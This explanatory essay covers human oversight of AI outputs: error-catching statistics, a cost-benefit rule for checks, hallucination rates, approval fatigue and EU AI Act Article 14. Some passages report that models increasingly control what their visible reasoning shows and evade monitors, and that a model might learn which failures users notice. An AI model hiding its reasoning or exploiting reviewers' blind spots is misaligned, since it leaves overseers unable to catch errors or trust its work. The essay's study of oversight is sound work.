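A small visible error can help people catch less visible ones only if it makes them check more, and for long enough to matter. Manzey and colleagues' experiment supports this, since students who saw one false diagnosis were still checking more two hours later. The extra checking also has to extend to other kinds of output, which is doubtful. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with missed alarms did not help people catch a false diagnosis. Finally, the checking has to catch errors, and the evidence for that is thin because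 some of Manzey and colleagues' students opened the right readings without taking them in. The failures in these experiments were also serious ones in a simulated life-support system, so applying the results to trivial errors is an extrapolation.

One opposing argument is that slips harm oversight by drawing attention to trivial faults, so that a reviewer who keeps correcting totals and typos starts to look mainly for those. Becker and colleagues' search experiments support part of this. Students who saw planted Ts found more real Ts and about as many real Os, so their attention shifted without measurable harm. But the students could spend a little longer on each image. A reviewer with one hour for a contract can't do that, so time spent on typos leaves less for everything else.

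A system that rarely errs leaves reviewers little to correct, so any exhaustion must come mostly from the checking itself, not from the slips. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, an alarm with frequent false warnings did make students worse at spotting real failures than no alarm at all, but that alarm was wrong 40% of the time.

Slips might also lead people to assume that serious faults would be equally obvious. A reviewer who has caught ten silly mistakes may conclude that the assistant's mistakes are easy to catch, because they don't know about the ones they missed. Papenmeier and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the errors fell on sentences that participants could not classify, they missed most of the errors and overestimated the labels' accuracy. But those participants did not see a mixture of obvious and hidden errors, so the experiment does not show that obvious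 errors cause the overconfidence.

None of these experiments directly tested whether obvious minor errors help or harm oversight. A direct test would give two groups the same contracts with the same hidden errors, but add obvious minor errors to only one group's copies. It would then compare how many hidden errors each group caught and how many sound clauses each rejected.

### How seldom a reviewer finds an error

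As systems improve, users see fewer errors to learn from. If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the reviewer finds one about every 17 outputs. If only 0.1% are wrong and the reviewer catches 20% of the errors, the reviewer finds one about every 5,000. The lower catch rate is plausible because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. At 20 outputs per working day, the first reviewer finds about one error a day, while the second finds about one a year and misses four others.

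A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So after 300 outputs without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free outputs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every error. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors, and has noticed none in 300 outputs, can rule out only error rates above about 5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 15,000 outputs with no noticed errors, or three years of work at 20 a day. Few AI models stay in use unchanged for that long, and each new version makes the old record less relevant.

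Visible errors may also disappear faster than hidden ones, because users complain about the errors they see. Suppose an assistant makes 10 errors in 100 outputs, and users notice 6 of them. An update then cuts the noticeable errors to 1 in 1,000 outputs but only halves the hidden ones. The assistant now seems 60 times more reliable to its users, although it is only about 5 times more reliable, and they would miss nearly all of its remaining errors.

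### When a check is worth its cost

Since reviewers cannot rely on slips to tell them when to check, they need another rule. A check is worthwhile on average if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

The cost includes checking time and any sound work that the reviewer redoes by mistake. For example, a lawyer might spend $150 of time checking a liability clause. If the lawyer rejects 10% of sound clauses and each needless rewrite costs $300, that adds about $30, for a total of about $180. The table uses invented figures to apply the condition to this clause and two other tasks. The rows marked "after a slip" assume a new user, whose estimate of the error rate roughly doubles after one mistake.

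| Output | Chance of an error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list | 5% | 95% | $2 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Packing list, after a slip | 9.5% | 95% | $2 | $0.18 | $0.50 |
| Letter to a client | 5% | 80% | $150 | $6.00 | $8 |
| Letter to a client, after a slip | 9.5% | 80% | $150 | $11.40 | $8 |
| Liability clause | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | $500 | $180 |
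| Liability clause, after a slip | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $180 |

Whether or not the assistant has made a slip, the clause is worth checking and the packing list is not. A slip changes the decision only for the letter, where the benefit of checking was already close to the effort it took.

How much people check should therefore depend mainly on the stakes. In the table, the possible loss varies by a factor of 50,000, while a slip only doubles a new user's estimate of the error rate and barely changes an experienced user's. A slip deserves more weight when it points to a cause that could also produce a serious error, such as a tendency to lose text near the end of long documents. But someone who relied only on recent slips would recount packing lists after a miscount and stop reading liability clauses after a month without visible errors.

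A month or even a year without visible errors rarely justifies dropping a high-stakes check. Checking the clause is worthwhile if more than about 0.36% of clauses are wrong. A lawyer who catches half of all errors would have to review about 1,700 clauses without finding one before being 95% confident that the error rate was below that threshold.

The condition also shows why the quality of a check matters as much as the error rate. Raising the chance of catching an error from 20% to 40% doubles the benefit of every check, and a check that never catches an error has no benefit, however high the stakes.

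But a firm that applies the condition strictly will never check its low-stakes outputs, so it will not find out if they get worse. Checking a small random sample can be worthwhile for the information alone, even when no single check saves more than it costs.

Checks are particularly burdensome for AI agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the burden of effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work alone. But agents can take irreversible actions, which increases the loss a check could prevent. A sensible compromise is to let an agent take easily undone steps freely and check it before steps that are hard to undo.

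### Models that guess, and models that are harder to monitor

Some AI models give wrong answers with no sign of doubt much more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they do not know the answer, which it calls the hallucination rate. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

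These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. The table converts them into results per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy of the two Gemini models, and their overall scores roughly equal right answers minus wrong ones. The row for Opus 5.5 assumes the same scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Share of its answers that were wrong |
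|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (estimate) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Any user would notice that Argon declined half the questions, but a wrong guess looks much like a right answer. Someone who judged these models by their visible failures would probably trust Opus 5.5 most, although its answers were wrong about five times as often as Argon's. The questions are hard, so all three models should do better on everyday ones. Still, a firm that replaces one model with another should reconsider how much it checks the answers, even if its staff haven't noticed any errors.

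Automated monitors, which are usually AI models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, do not get bored or need reminders to stay alert. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to.

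Much of this research concerns agents that evade a monitor rather than agents that make honest mistakes. However, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things monitors should detect, and a mistaken step is harder to find if the model never writes it down. This lowers the chance of catching an error, which is one term in the condition for checking. Each existing check is then worth less, while an error could do just as much harm, so overseers need better checks.

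### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": current agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent works quickly and repeatedly asks for permission while its user is trying to do their own work. The user starts approving requests without reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses track of what is happening and gets less practice at the task, so they are poorly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

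Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk but do not measure. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which users then scrutinise even less. A model might also learn which failures users are likely to notice. This would be another reason for visible errors to disappear faster than hidden ones.

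Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence for its parts varies. Some of the evidence concerns shortcuts, such as experienced developers assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also documents the shortcuts developers use when they oversee software agents. Such shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the developers' abilities have declined.

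The evidence on fatigue is mixed too. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Fatigue may explain some of that drop, but it cannot explain why they approved most of the early ones. A break can cure tiredness, but only practice can restore lost skill. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* describes an ongoing doctoral project, begun in November 2026, on how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people who oversee agents.

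Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They may underestimate how much developers can adapt too. Claude Code, for example, no longer asks for approval of every step by default.

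Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will give overseers what they need. But they note that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The experiments with current AI support their caution, since explanations sometimes raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

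Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, as some people expect. They argue that nobody has demonstrated AI that reliable, and that training AI on people's approval would carry over those people's weaknesses. This is a good argument for keeping oversight now, though it leaves open how much oversight a much more reliable system would need.

They recommend combining several remedies, including breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors, with rest or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They also suggest asking for approval less often and batching related actions. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than individual requests, which gives this some support. The evidence is weaker for their suggestion that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. In Schlicker and colleagues'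 experiment, physicians who did this were no better at resisting an AI that had become unreliable.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance. Tracking can also backfire if reviewers try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer whose employer counts seconds per approval can wait before clicking.

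### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to trust the output automatically or too much.

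These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the 2027 date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

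Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which fits the principle that stakes should determine the amount of checking. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, a warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed alarm. A written warning might therefore satisfy the article's wording but change little, and practice with realistic errors would probably do more.

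*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The organisation that uses the system largely determines working conditions, including how many cases each reviewer must handle in an hour. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

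For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, together they would catch 36%. But if the same lookalikes fooled both of them, the second person would add little. The requirement need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.
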